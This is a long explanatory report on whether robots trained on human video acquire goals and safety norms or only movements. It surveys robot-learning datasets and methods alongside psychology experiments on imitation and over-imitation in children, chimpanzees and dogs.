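# Whether robots learning from human video acquire human goals or only human movements

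## What would a robot copy if it copied a movement, a goal or a norm?

Robots that handle objects increasingly learn from video of people. A company or laboratory films someone cooking, tidying or assembling parts, usually with a camera on the person's head, and uses the recordings to train the software that controls a robot's arms and hands. Engineers can check fairly easily whether the robot does the task, but it is harder to tell whether it learned the person's movements, the result the person wanted, or the rules the person followed along the way. This matters for safety because a robot that learned to get results without learning the rules may get them in ways that no careful person would use. Developers also often train the robot further by trial and error, which could preserve the rules or weaken them.

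Suppose a person carries a pan of hot soup from the stove to the table. A child sits on the near side. Reaching over the child's head would be quickest, but the person walks around the child's chair and sets the pan down from the far side.

The movement here is the path the body takes: the steps, the turn around the chair, and the lowering of the arms at a certain spot. The goal is the intended outcome, which is soup on the table. The norm is a rule about acceptable ways to reach an outcome, in this case that nobody carries hot liquid over a person. Norms that protect people or property, like this one, are safety conventions.

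Anyone who watches the scene once sees all three together. They come apart when the scene changes.

| Scene | Copier of the movement | Copier of the goal alone | Copier of the goal and the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the same chair | Makes the detour | Takes the easiest way, perhaps over the child | Goes around the child |
| No child | Makes the detour | Goes straight to the table | Goes straight to the table |
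| Child on the far side | Makes the same detour, and ends by holding the pan over the child | Takes the easiest way, which may or may not pass over the child | Keeps the pan clear of the child |
| Table moved across the room | Lowers the pan where the table used to be | Finds the table | Finds the table and keeps clear of anyone on the way |

If a robot copies only the movement, its detour adds a few seconds and harms nobody when there is no child in the room. If the child is on the far side, the same detour brings the hot pan right to the child. The original path was safe because of where it ran relative to the child, and a copy of the path alone leaves that out. A robot that copies the goal may still go around the child if a chair blocks the direct way or its arm is too short to reach across, but a longer arm or a lower chair would be enough to change its route. Only a robot that copies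 the norm goes around the child reliably.

The norm could be described as part of the goal. If the person's goal was "soup on the table and nobody scalded", there are two things to copy instead of three. Separating the norm from the goal is still useful in practice, because a camera pointed at the table afterwards shows whether the soup arrived but not whether the pan went over the child or around. A test that scores only the end state will pass a robot that ignores the norm.

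Psychologists have terms for these kinds of copying, developed in experiments on children and apes. Imitation means copying how an action is done. Emulation means reproducing its result by whatever means the learner finds. Some psychologists further distinguish emulators who work out what the other person was trying to do from those who simply find the result worth having. Over-imitation means copying actions that visibly contribute nothing to the result, as when a child sees someone tap a lid twice before opening a box and taps it twice as well. The detour around the chair resembles the tapping in that it does nothing to get the soup onto the table, so a learner that keeps only what the result requires will drop it.

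### What it takes for a robot to have a goal

From here on, this report uses a functional definition of "goal" that can apply to a machine: a robot has a goal if it adjusts its behaviour to reach a certain outcome when circumstances change. An experimenter can test whether a robot has the goal of putting soup on the table by moving the table, blocking the usual way or swapping the pan for a heavier one. The robot has the goal if it still gets the soup to the table by different routes, but only the movement if its arms repeat the old path and let go of the pan over the bare floor. Similarly, a robot has the norm of keeping the pan away from people if it does so wherever they sit, even when the forbidden way would be quicker.

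Goals in this sense come in degrees. A policy may still work when a table has moved a few inches but fail in a different kitchen, so a claim that a robot has a goal is incomplete unless it specifies which changes the robot could handle.

Many people will find this definition too weak, and they are right that a robot might pass every test above and still want nothing. A thermostat adjusts its behaviour to reach an outcome, but few people would say it wants the room warm. A person who wants the soup on the table also has beliefs about soup, can say why it should go there, and would be annoyed to spill it, but a functional goal requires none of these.

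The thinner, functional sense is enough for questions of safety. A robot that spills hot soup on a child does the same harm whether or not it wanted anything. The people in the kitchen need to know what the robot will do in arrangements its makers never filmed, and the functional definition covers that. If real wanting would make a robot behave differently somewhere, say by searching harder for a way around an obstacle, a wide enough set of tests would show the difference. Someone assessing risk can ignore any wanting that never affects behaviour. Experimenters can also check whether a robot has a goal in this functional sense, but they cannot yet check whether it wants anything.

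### How a robot learns from people

A trained function called a policy controls such a robot. Many times during a task, it takes in camera images and usually an instruction, such as "put the soup on the table", and outputs the robot's next actions. Training sets the policy's internal numbers, so an engineer can't look up a line of code to check whether the policy includes the norm "never over a person".

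Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which extend a model already trained on large amounts of images and text so that it can produce robot actions. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1, its VLA for humanoid robots, on first-person human video, real and simulated robot recordings, and other synthetic data. A newer family, world action models, also predicts how the scene will change as the robot acts.

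Behaviour cloning is the basic way to train a policy on demonstrations. At each moment in a recording, the policy predicts what the demonstrator did next, and training adjusts the policy to make the recorded action more probable. Machine-learning researchers often call this imitation learning, but the name can mislead, because a policy trained this way might learn the movement, the goal or some mixture. The training signal depends only on how closely the predicted actions match the recorded ones. It doesn't measure whether the soup arrived, and the child matters only as part of the picture from which the policy makes its prediction. *EgoWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty with first-person human video: behaviour cloning mixes content that could transfer to a robot, such as objects, scenes and the meaning of the task, with content that cannot, such as the shape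 of the human body.

A learner's embodiment is the body it acts with, including its reach, strength and sensors. A robot arm bolted to a kitchen counter cannot walk around a chair, so it cannot reproduce the detour. A robot with very long arms could easily pass the pan over the child, and the human recordings may contain no example of a person who could have done this but chose not to.

Teleoperation avoids the mismatch between human and robot bodies. A person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the robot's camera images and actions, so nobody has to translate human motion into robot motion afterwards. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is expensive, because every hour of data takes up an hour of a robot and its operator.

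Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrator. The robot tries the task, often in simulation, a reward scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Whether the robot learns to follow a norm therefore depends a good deal on what the reward measures. If it measures only whether the soup reaches the table, carrying the pan over the child's head scores as well as going around. If it also favours speed, the quicker route over the child's head scores higher.

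### How much human video there is

The question has become pressing because the supply of human video has grown so fast. In May 2025, *EgoDex* described its 829 hours of first-person recordings, made with Apple's Vision Pro headset, as the largest dataset of dexterous human manipulation to date.

The open part of NVIDIA's Human-1M alone is more than a hundred times that size. The company announced the dataset in October 2026, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026), described synchronised video from three viewpoints with 3D hand tracking. On NVIDIA's blog, Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, puts the open human video at 100,000 hours, or about fifty years of full-time filming by one person. The figure of one million hours for the whole collection comes from a robotics blogger, O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, who writes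 that NVIDIA is holding back the other 900,000. According to 凤凰网, partners in the company's Cosmos Coalition can get the full set.

Other collections have reached a similar size. *Egocentric-100K* holds 100,405 hours of manual work, averaging about seven hours per worker, which implies some 14,000 people. Ma and colleagues cite Dyna-2, a model trained on a million hours.

Their own corpus, Open-HumanWAM-50K, is smaller, but they document its contents in detail. They started with about 104,000 hours from five existing collections, including EgoDex, and kept 50,000 after removing stretches where the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or little was happening. Roughly four-fifths of the remaining footage is internet video. Because the collections share footage in this way, adding up their published hours would count some of it twice.

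Each clip in the corpus comes with a language description, which typically names the task, and a record of hand motion. These correspond fairly well to the goal and the movement. The norm has no label. A description might mention that the person went around the child, but the labeling scheme doesn't require the reason.

Even the movement is recorded incompletely. Ma and colleagues store an action as sixteen numbers, eight for each hand, giving the position and orientation of the wrist and how far the hand is open. They measure the wrists relative to the camera and leave out walking, because they found it hard to get a useful training signal from the irregular motion of the head and body. In the soup example, the person holds the pan steady in front of the camera while walking around the child, so the sixteen numbers would hardly change. The detour, which is the one thing the person did for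 the child's sake, would be visible only in the pictures. A world action model also trains on predicting those pictures, so it would still get some information about the detour, but the numbers that specify the robot's actions would contain almost none.

Developers have good reasons to keep collecting human video. In *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*, an episode of a podcast on robotics research, Paxton (2026) says that first-person video is cheap to gather, covers the breadth of real human tasks and shows real physics. Ma and colleagues also found that each doubling of the hours of human video raised robots' success rates in unfamiliar scenes by about the same amount. There is now a labour market for the footage. In *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, Shao (2026) reports that Memories.ai, a startup whose customers include three frontier AI laboratories, recruits gig workers to film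 themselves doing physical tasks.

NVIDIA trained GR00T 2, a world action model, on robot data and human data that included the 100,000 open hours. NVIDIA said in a December 2026 press release that the model helps robots learn dexterous skills from human demonstrations and transfer them from one robot body to another. Docca reports that Foxconn is using it in server manufacturing and that Nexuni is testing it on laundry.

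A third company, MicroAGI, trained GR00T 2 further with RL in simulation to swap Ethernet cables with a robotic arm. The model thus learned from human video first and from reward afterwards, which is the sequence at issue here. Swapping cables involves few norms that RL could weaken, so carrying soup past a child would be a better test. Researchers have so far studied norms and RL mostly in policies that learned from robot demonstrations, such as teleoperated ones, and applying their results to a robot that learned from human video requires further argument.

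## Do children and apes copy the movement or the goal?

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with young children. If a one-year-old watches an adult open a box and opens it the same way, the child may have copied the adult's hand movements, or may have wanted the box open and used the obvious method. Neither a one-year-old nor a chimpanzee can say which, so researchers must infer this from what the learner does next.

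### Learning from failed attempts

One way to find out is to show children a failed attempt, so that they never see the intended result. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys built in the laboratory, so that no child could have played with them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull, and another was a box with a buzzer that sounded when someone pressed a recessed button with a stick. Ten children watched an adult succeed at these tasks. Another ten watched him try and fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, and the stick came down beside the button. He failed three times with each toy, without saying anything about the task or looking disappointed. Each child then had the toy for 20 seconds.

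The children who had seen only failures produced the intended result in 40 of 50 trials, against 38 of 50 for those who had seen it done. They were about as quick, and they didn't go through a period of trial and error first. If they had been copying the adult's movements, they would have let a hand slip off the dumbbell too. Children rarely worked out the right action from the toys alone. Ten others who saw no demonstration produced the result in 24% of trials, and the last ten, who watched the adult handle the toys with no particular aim, did so in 20%.

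Meltzoff then tested whether children needed to see a person make the motion. He built a device whose pincers gripped the dumbbell, pulled outward and slipped off, much as the adult's fingers had. Of sixty more 18-month-olds, half watched a person fail and half watched the device fail. Afterwards, 60% of those who had watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with only 10% of those who had watched the device, although both groups had been equally attentive. The device group did no better than children in the first experiment who had seen no demonstration. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age interpret people's movements, but not a machine's, in terms of goals.

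Other psychologists think this credits the children with too much. *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation* (Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2002 experiment in which Huang, Heyes and Charman showed infants the objects before and after the target action, but not the action itself. These infants performed the action as often as infants who had watched a failed attempt. Huang and colleagues argued that infants learn about outcomes and need not think about anyone's intentions. Their argument does not easily explain why almost no infants pulled the dumbbell apart after watching the pincers handle it just as the person did. Both explanations still give the child a goal in the functional sense, because the child is aiming at a result rather than repeating a movement.

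The ability seems to develop early in the second year. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006) report in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* that other laboratories repeated Meltzoff's result with 18-month-olds and also found it at 15 months, but not at 12. They point out that the test is demanding because the child has to imagine an outcome that never happened, and that younger infants may understand goals they can see.

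### When there is nothing but the movement to copy

The same 18-month-olds also copied movements. Some of them watched an adult handle Meltzoff's toys with no particular goal, for example by running the stick across the top of the box. Nine of the ten children who watched him copied at least one of these pointless acts, compared with two of the other thirty.

Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, tested whether a visible destination changes what infants copy. An adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. For some infants the mouse ended up in a toy house, and for others it stopped at the same spot with no house there. Infants of both ages who saw the house usually just put the mouse inside, without the hopping or the noises. Infants who saw no house were more likely to make the mouse hop. The adult moved the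 same way in both cases, so the infants must have taken the hopping as a way of getting to the house when there was one, and as the goal itself when there wasn't.

Carpenter and colleagues had to exclude many infants who didn't cooperate. Sakkalou and colleagues adapted the game so that they could include every infant, and played it with 37 infants aged 13 months. When the demonstration ended at a house, 35% of the infants put their animal in a house and 8% made it hop. When it ended on a bare board, 19% made it hop and 3% took it to the far end. This is the same pattern as in the original study, but it comes from a minority of the infants, because more than half in each condition did neither.

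Children might put a toy in a house simply because it is a container. To test this, Sakkalou and colleagues also had the adult stand the animal on top of a tower, and the results were nearly the same as with the house (30% and 11%). The infants' response therefore can't depend entirely on having a container to fill, though a tower is still a more obvious place to put a toy than the end of a plank.

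Froese and Leavens (2014) argue in *The direct perception hypothesis* that people and apes usually see straight away what an action is for, and that this makes them overlook its physical details. When the purpose is unclear, the details stand out and the observer copies them. This explanation fits the aimless handling of the toys and the mouse with no house. If it is right, someone watching a person bring soup to the table would tend to miss the step around the child's chair, because the purpose of the trip is so plain.

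### The opaque box and the clear box

Apes appear to make a similar distinction when they can see how a device works. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) gave the same puzzle box to 12 chimpanzees, aged two to six, at a sanctuary in Uganda, and to 16 three- and four-year-olds at nurseries in Scotland. A person first removed a bolt on top of the box and poked a metal rod into the hole beneath, which achieved nothing because a barrier inside kept the rod away from the reward. The person then opened a small door at the front and used the rod to draw out the reward, which was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children. Each learner saw this three times before having a turn.

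One box had opaque walls and the other had transparent walls, through which a learner could see the rod hit the barrier. A learner who copies the movement should poke the top hole of both boxes, whereas one who copies the goal should skip that hole on the transparent box. With the opaque box, a learner who copies the goal cannot tell which steps matter.

| Median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole | Opaque box | Clear box |
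|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees that started with the clear box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who started with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who started with the clear box | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless poking when they couldn't see inside the box and left it out when they could. Those that started with the clear box mostly kept skipping the top hole when the box was opaque, so they seem to have remembered what was inside. Horner and Whiten also checked that the animals understood the problem. Given a choice of two rakes, the same chimpanzees usually picked the one that could touch the food and usually avoided a rake with a transparent barrier in front of it.

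The children kept poking the top hole whether or not they could see that this was useless. In a pilot study, other children had told the experimenter that the game was about copying her. Horner and Whiten therefore had her tell each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, then leave the room during the child's turn, but this did not change what the children did. Children of this age know enough about cause and effect to recognise a useless step, and psychologists disagree about why they repeat it.

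The chimpanzees still copied some movements. The front door could be lifted or slid open, and each animal saw only one method. Those that had seen the door lifted then lifted it in a median of 96% of their openings, compared with 33% for those that had seen it slid. The poking is weaker evidence of imitation, because chimpanzees readily push sticks into holes and may have learned only which hole to try. But researchers have also trained apes to copy gestures on request. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development*, a 2018 review, concludes from this that apes can copy bodily actions, though less exactly than children do.

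Apes therefore seem able to copy movements but often prefer not to. Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) reached a similar conclusion in *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*. Using a procedure much like Meltzoff's, they found that chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, while children often reproduced the actions. Horner and Whiten note that chimpanzees that saw a person fail with one of two possible methods tended to try the other.

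In many settings this is the more intelligent way to learn, but such a learner would also skip the detour around the child's chair.

### Objects that move by themselves

A person produced the result in all of these demonstrations except the one with the pincers, so learners could learn from both the person's movements and what happened to the object. Ghost displays remove the person. The experimenter moves the object by hidden means, such as making a door slide open by itself, and then gives the learner a turn. If learners do as well after a ghost display as after watching someone, they needed to see only the result.

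Children as young as 17 months can learn from watching an object move by itself, according to *The Ghosts in the Computer*. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* summarises research in which two-year-olds saw the door of a box move by itself and then pushed or pulled it in the same direction. Great apes also opened the door, but they did not match the direction. In another experiment, chimpanzees could get food by lifting or poking an apparatus, but they learned to use it only after watching a trained chimpanzee do so.

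If chimpanzees were pure emulators, they should learn well from a ghost display, which shows only the result. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* offers two explanations for why they usually don't. A ghost display gives no cues about what anyone is trying to achieve, and chimpanzees may rely on such cues more than psychologists used to think. The chimpanzee also watches alone, which may reduce its motivation. Only one study has found emulation in apes with a ghost display, and only in the version that included a social presence.

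*Neural responses when learning spatial and object sequencing tasks via imitation* cites experiments in which human children and adults also did worse after a ghost display than after watching a live model. Seeing the result is thus enough for some learning, but seeing someone act adds to it. The reason is harder to establish. A person's actions could provide information about the movement or about the aim, or people may simply be more interesting to watch than objects moving on their own.

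### Why would an infant press a lamp with its head?

In the 1980s Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and switched on a lamp with their forehead. Many of the infants later did the same, and Wang and Meltzoff (2020), in *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children*, note that no infant in the control groups did. The infants seemed to be simply copying the movement, since using a hand would have been much easier.

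György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király suspected that the infants were responding to the adult's apparent choice. In 2002 they repeated the experiment with 27 infants of the same age. Some saw the adult press the lamp with her forehead while her hands rested on the table, and others saw her do it while both hands held a blanket around her, as if she were cold. Schwier and colleagues recount that, a week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands pressed the lamp with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen occupied hands. All of the infants also used their hands.

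Gergely and his colleagues proposed that infants reason about efficiency. If an adult's hands are full, the infant infers that she is using her head because she has to. The infant's own hands are free, so the infant can ignore the odd method. If the adult's hands are free, she could have used them, so the infant infers that using her head must offer some advantage and tries it.

This ability would be very useful to a learner. If the person carrying soup walks around the child's chair when the direct way to the table is open, the goal of delivering the soup doesn't explain the detour. A learner that reasoned as these infants supposedly did would conclude that there was some reason for the detour and might keep it without knowing anything about burns. If a cupboard had blocked the person's direct way, the same learner would drop the detour once the way was clear.

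Schwier and colleagues found a similar pattern in 32 infants aged 12 months, using a toy dog and a house. An adult walked the dog up to the front door and then made it jump down the chimney. The door was locked for half of the infants and open for the other half, but it was always open when the infants took their turns. Of the infants who had seen the demonstration with the door open, 81% used the chimney at least once, compared with 44% of those who had seen it with the door locked. But the difference appeared only on the second of two turns, and another 15 infants had dropped out because they were fussy or not interested.

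Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for the head touch, based on motor resonance. Paulus (2012) writes that psychologists had looked for the basic sensory and motor mechanisms behind infant imitation for almost a century. Motor resonance is one of these mechanisms, and it makes infants more likely to copy an action that matches what their own bodies can do. An infant who leans towards a lamp puts both hands on the table for support. The adult with free hands also had her hands on the table, but the adult with the blanket did not, so her action was a poorer match for what the infant could do.

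*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) describes how Paulus and colleagues added new versions of the demonstration to separate the two explanations. In one, a button held the blanket closed and the adult's hands hung free beneath it. In another she held her hands in the air, and in a third she rested each hand on a ball on the table. Infants copied the head touch most often when her hands were on the table, with or without the balls, as motor resonance predicts. If they had been reasoning about efficiency, they should have copied it when her hands were free under the blanket and ignored it when the balls kept her hands busy.

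Beisert and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, attributed the difference to distraction, since infants looking at an adult oddly wrapped in a blanket may notice less of what her head is doing. They first reproduced the original result: 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when her hands were occupied. They then let another group get used to the blanket before the demonstration, and 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch even though her hands were occupied. When her hands were free but the experimenters added distractions, 8 of 15 did. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* described the work as a much simpler explanation of the 2002 finding.

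The group used to the blanket is the strongest evidence against the efficiency account, because the adult still had an obvious reason to use her head and the infants copied her anyway. The drop to 8 of 15 is much weaker evidence, since groups this small could easily differ by that much by chance. But neither rival account explains all the results. Motor resonance doesn't explain why getting used to a blanket matters, and distraction doesn't obviously explain why hands on balls would be less distracting than hands in the air. Neither easily explains the result with the dog and the chimney, where the infants didn't have to lean and nobody wore a blanket. However, an infant might find a door that has just opened more attractive than one that was open all along.

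The argument continued in 2012 with *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj's commentary on the alternative model from Paulus and colleagues. In the 2017 experiment, infants of 13 to 16 months could reproduce a new action from memory but showed no sign of rational inference. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025) still write in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* that 12-month-olds expect others to pursue their goals efficiently.

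These positions are more compatible than they sound, because an infant may well notice inefficiency without using it to decide what to copy. Much of the evidence that infants expect efficiency comes from how long they look at an event, and Schwier and colleagues note that an infant could look longer at a roundabout route just because it is unusual. Laboratories on both sides have reproduced the finding that infants copy differently depending on whether the demonstrator's hands are free or occupied, so the effect is fairly well established. But it is no longer good evidence that infants reason about why someone chose a movement, and the chimney experiment is too small to settle the question alone.

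### Changing the situation

All of these experimenters changed the situation so that copying the movement and pursuing the goal would lead to different behaviour, as moving the table did in the soup example.

The method is easy to get wrong. The blanket was meant to change only whether the adult's hands were free, but it also changed where her hands were and how odd she looked, and researchers have spent years trying to separate the three effects. The learner also has to be physically capable of both responses. Meltzoff's children did worst with a plastic square that they had to fit over a peg, whether or not they had seen it done, because their fingers were too clumsy. A child could therefore understand the goal and still fail with that toy.

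The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. Most of the chimpanzees got their reward out of the box, and the three that didn't had mashed the food into the bottom of the tube. Horner and Whiten analyzed where the rod went rather than success rates, which is how they found that the chimpanzees had dropped a step that the children kept.

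## Why do people copy actions that serve no purpose?

The Scottish nursery children faithfully copied the useless poking. A child who copied the person with the soup just as faithfully would also detour around the chair, without knowing why. Whether that child had learned a norm would depend on why the child was copying.

In *‘Over-imitation’*, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues review 54 experiments published between 2005 and 2018. Most resemble Horner and Whiten's clear-box test, and experimenters count how many useless steps the participant repeats.

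Experiments on copying need a control group that sees no demonstration, because people sometimes perform a useless action without having seen anyone do it. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) describes an experiment with five-year-olds and a box that had a useless lever and a useless button. Half of the control group pushed the lever, compared with 57% of children after a demonstration, so the lever provides little evidence of copying. The button provides much better evidence, since 11% pressed it without a demonstration and 74% after one.

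People don't grow out of over-imitation. Hoehl and colleagues report that on the most widely used puzzle box, 23-month-olds copy almost none of the useless steps, preschool children copy many, and adults copy nearly all. The task matters too. When the useless steps came in the middle of a familiar task such as making a sandwich, five-year-olds copied fewer than three-year-olds. In *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017) estimate that about 60% of studies had used the same puzzle box. In their own task, an adult wound a string around a bottle for no reason before bending a pipe cleaner into a hook that could lift out a prize. Only a third of the French and Serbian children who saw this copied the winding.

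Participants in a laboratory may also copy because they think the experimenter wants them to. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, therefore tested visitors to Edinburgh Zoo who did not realise they were in an experiment. They put a transparent puzzle box among the public games. When a visitor came near, a woman posing as another visitor performed the same useless steps with the bolt and rod as in Horner and Whiten's experiment, then drew a note out of the front, laughed at it, put it back and walked away. Of 100 visitors who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps, compared with 18 of 121 who had watched nobody. Adults did so about as often as children.

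Adults can also quickly stop copying useless steps. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, let students think the experiment had finished, then asked them to check whether a second box contained its reward. Students who had averaged about three useless steps out of five on the first box performed almost none on the second. But these students had seen someone open the box the short way, whereas the zoo visitors had seen only one method. Adults may copy everything when they have seen only one method, and drop the extra steps once they know a shorter way and nobody seems to expect the longer one.

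### Mistaking the act for a cause

When learning to use an unfamiliar ticket machine by watching a stranger, it makes sense to copy every button press, since any of them might matter. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that young children copy this way automatically because they take each step an adult deliberately performs on a new object to be a cause of the result, even if they can see that it does nothing.

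Lyons and colleagues tried to stop children from copying useless steps by first training 63 of them, aged three to five, to spot such steps. For example, an experimenter tapped a jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur, then praised children who said the feather was unnecessary. The children then watched him take a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar transparent object, again with a useless step, and he left the room while they had their turn. They copied the useless step far more often than children who had seen no demonstration performed it, and those who had done best in training copied it as much as the rest. Another group heard an explicit warning that he might do something silly and that they should leave it out, but they copied the useless step just as often.

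The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment using an object in two halves. The experimenter did something useless to one half, then took the turtle out of the other. When a connector joined the halves, many children copied the useless act. Without the connector, the act could not have affected the turtle, and children performed it no more often than a control group. Children who were only being sociable should have copied it in both versions. However, the two versions included only 29 children in total, and the difference between the versions was only just statistically significant.

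Later results are hard to explain by causal confusion alone. Hoehl and colleagues describe five-year-olds who planned to perform a useless step but couldn't say why, although they could easily explain the necessary steps. In another experiment, children who had copied a useless step were more likely to call it silly afterwards. A child who calls a step silly probably doesn't believe it opens the box.

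### Copying to be like someone

Children may also copy because they like the other person or want to join in. McGuigan and colleagues describe the main experiment supporting this, which Nielsen and Blank published in 2011. Four- and five-year-olds watched one adult open a box with useless steps and another open it without them. One adult then left, and the other handed over the box and stayed. Children tended to copy the useless steps if the adult who had performed them was still there, and to leave them out if she had gone. Both groups knew the box would open without the extra steps, so a mistaken belief about the box can't explain the difference.

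A child might still have taken the handover as a hint to use that adult's method. McGuigan and colleagues repeated the experiment with students and varied who handed over the box. Which adult stayed made no detectable difference, but the students did respond to how common the useless steps had been.

| What the students had watched | Average number of useless steps performed, out of five |
|---|---|
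| Two demonstrations, both with useless steps | 3.7 |
| Two demonstrations, one with useless steps | 1.0 |
| Four demonstrations, three with useless steps | 2.8 |

McGuigan and colleagues conclude that adults conform to the majority, which is also a social motive but has little to do with liking a particular person. The zoo visitors had even less reason to seek approval, because the woman they copied was a stranger who had already left.

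### Copying because that is how it is done

A third possibility is that the child thinks the useless step is part of the activity. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, compare this with soccer, where players move the ball with their feet although other ways would be more effective. Carrying the ball into the goal by hand doesn't count as scoring.

All three explanations predict that children will copy the useless step, so the copying alone can't show which explanation is right. Keupp and colleagues looked instead at what children do when someone else leaves the step out.

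| What the child thinks about the useless step | Copies it at first | Still copies it after seeing the task work without it | Corrects someone who succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps to cause the result | Yes | No | No |
| Doing it makes me more like the person I watched | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is part of how this ought to be done | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A child has a reason to correct someone whose attempt has already worked only if the child thinks the useless step is obligatory. Kenward reported in 2012 that preschool children do make such corrections. Keupp and colleagues tested this with 95 children, aged three and five, who each played three games. In one game, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, which had no effect, and then released a marble that rolled down and rang a bell. After the child's turn, a puppet played twice, once with the useless step and once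 without it, and the bell rang both times.

Every child copied a useless step in at least one game. About half objected at least once when a puppet left the step out, but they hardly ever objected when it included the step. Their objections were mostly about what the puppet must do, and some came after the bell had rung. On their next turn, the children still often copied the step, though less often than before.

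The adult had told some children that she was going to ring the bell. She told others, who already knew about the bell, that she was going to "dax", a made-up word that presented the whole sequence as an activity with its own name. The two groups copied the useless step about equally often, but the children who heard "dax" objected more when the puppet skipped it. Copying rates alone would not have shown this difference in how binding the step seemed to the children.

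These results are good evidence that some children treat the step as a norm, but they don't show that all over-imitation works this way. Half of the children never objected, although all of them copied. The puppet had made deliberate mistakes in a warm-up to get the children used to correcting it. This probably led to more objections, though it doesn't explain why the children objected almost only to omissions. When the experimenter asked, the five-year-olds called the omission a mistake, whereas the three-year-olds did no better than guessing.

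Three-year-olds may need very little evidence to infer a norm. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), an adult performed an action once, with nothing in her words or manner to suggest a rule. The children still protested when a puppet acted differently. A learner like this could acquire the soup-carrier's norm from one trip across the kitchen, but would also pick up many norms that nobody holds. If the person was humming, the child might conclude that people should hum when they carry soup.

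### Several motives at once

Most researchers now accept that over-imitation has more than one cause. Schleihauf and Hoehl propose a dual-process account, in which children first copy quickly and without much thought, especially when a step looks like something that usually has an effect, such as pressing a button. They think about the step only if something prompts them to, such as seeing that it plainly can't affect the reward or watching someone succeed without it. Social motives and norms then influence whether they keep copying it.

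To test this, Schleihauf and Hoehl had one adult tear up another's drawing in front of a child, while a third comforted the victim. Either the offender or the helper then opened a box using four useless steps, and the child had a turn alone. Next, whichever of the two had not yet opened the box showed the child how to do it without those steps. If the account is right, children should copy the offender as much as the helper at first, and begin to favour the helper only once they know that the steps are useless.

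The first prediction held up reasonably well. Children copied an average of 1.6 useless steps from the offender and 2.1 from the helper. The difference was not statistically significant, though a modest difference could easily go undetected with groups of about thirty. Children were also much more likely to copy steps that touched the box than clapping or tapping a hand. The evidence for the second prediction is weak. After seeing the short way, children who had learned the useless steps from the helper still performed more of them than the control group, while those who had learned from the offender did not clearly do so. But a direct comparison of the helper and offender groups found no significant difference.

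Even so, a mixture of motives fits the evidence better than any single one. Causal confusion can explain why children ignored the disconnected half of the turtle object when they were alone, and norms can explain why they corrected a puppet that had already rung the bell. *The role of context in “overimitation”* adds that observers may take a repetitive, inefficient movement to be the goal itself, as infants seemed to do when the toy mouse hopped to no particular place.

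### Other cultures and other animals

Researchers have found over-imitation in children in southern Africa, Aboriginal Australia, Japan and Vanuatu, but it doesn't appear everywhere at the same age. Hoehl and colleagues report that Aka children aged four to seven, from a hunter-gatherer community in the Central African Republic, copied almost no useless steps. Children of the same age from the neighbouring Ngandu did copy them, and so did Aka adults. The difference may come from how much a community values conformity in its children. Aka children grow up to take part in their culture without much early over-imitation, so it can't be the only way to learn a community's norms.

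Experiments have so far found no over-imitation in apes. Hoehl and colleagues describe the results from orangutans and bonobos as consistent with Horner and Whiten's results from chimpanzees. A 2023 review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, disputes several claims about what only humans can do, but it calls the absence of over-imitation in apes the most compelling of them.

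Dogs are an exception. *Watched or not* summarises experiments in which a person touched coloured dots on a wall, which did not help to get food. Dogs copied this more often when the person was their caregiver than when it was a stranger, and often did so after they had already eaten the food. In *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, Mackie and Huber (2024) gave some of their 81 dogs a chance to learn beforehand that stepping on a box did not release a ball. These dogs still copied the stepping.

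In *Overimitation in Dogs*, Huber, Kubala and Cimarelli (2022) found no significant overall link between a dog's copying and the quality of its relationship with its caregiver, which weakens what seems the obvious explanation, that dogs copy out of affection. Touching the dots shows only that a dog copies. Evidence of a norm would require something like the children's protest, such as a dog objecting when another dog goes straight to the food.

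### Can pointless rules be useful?

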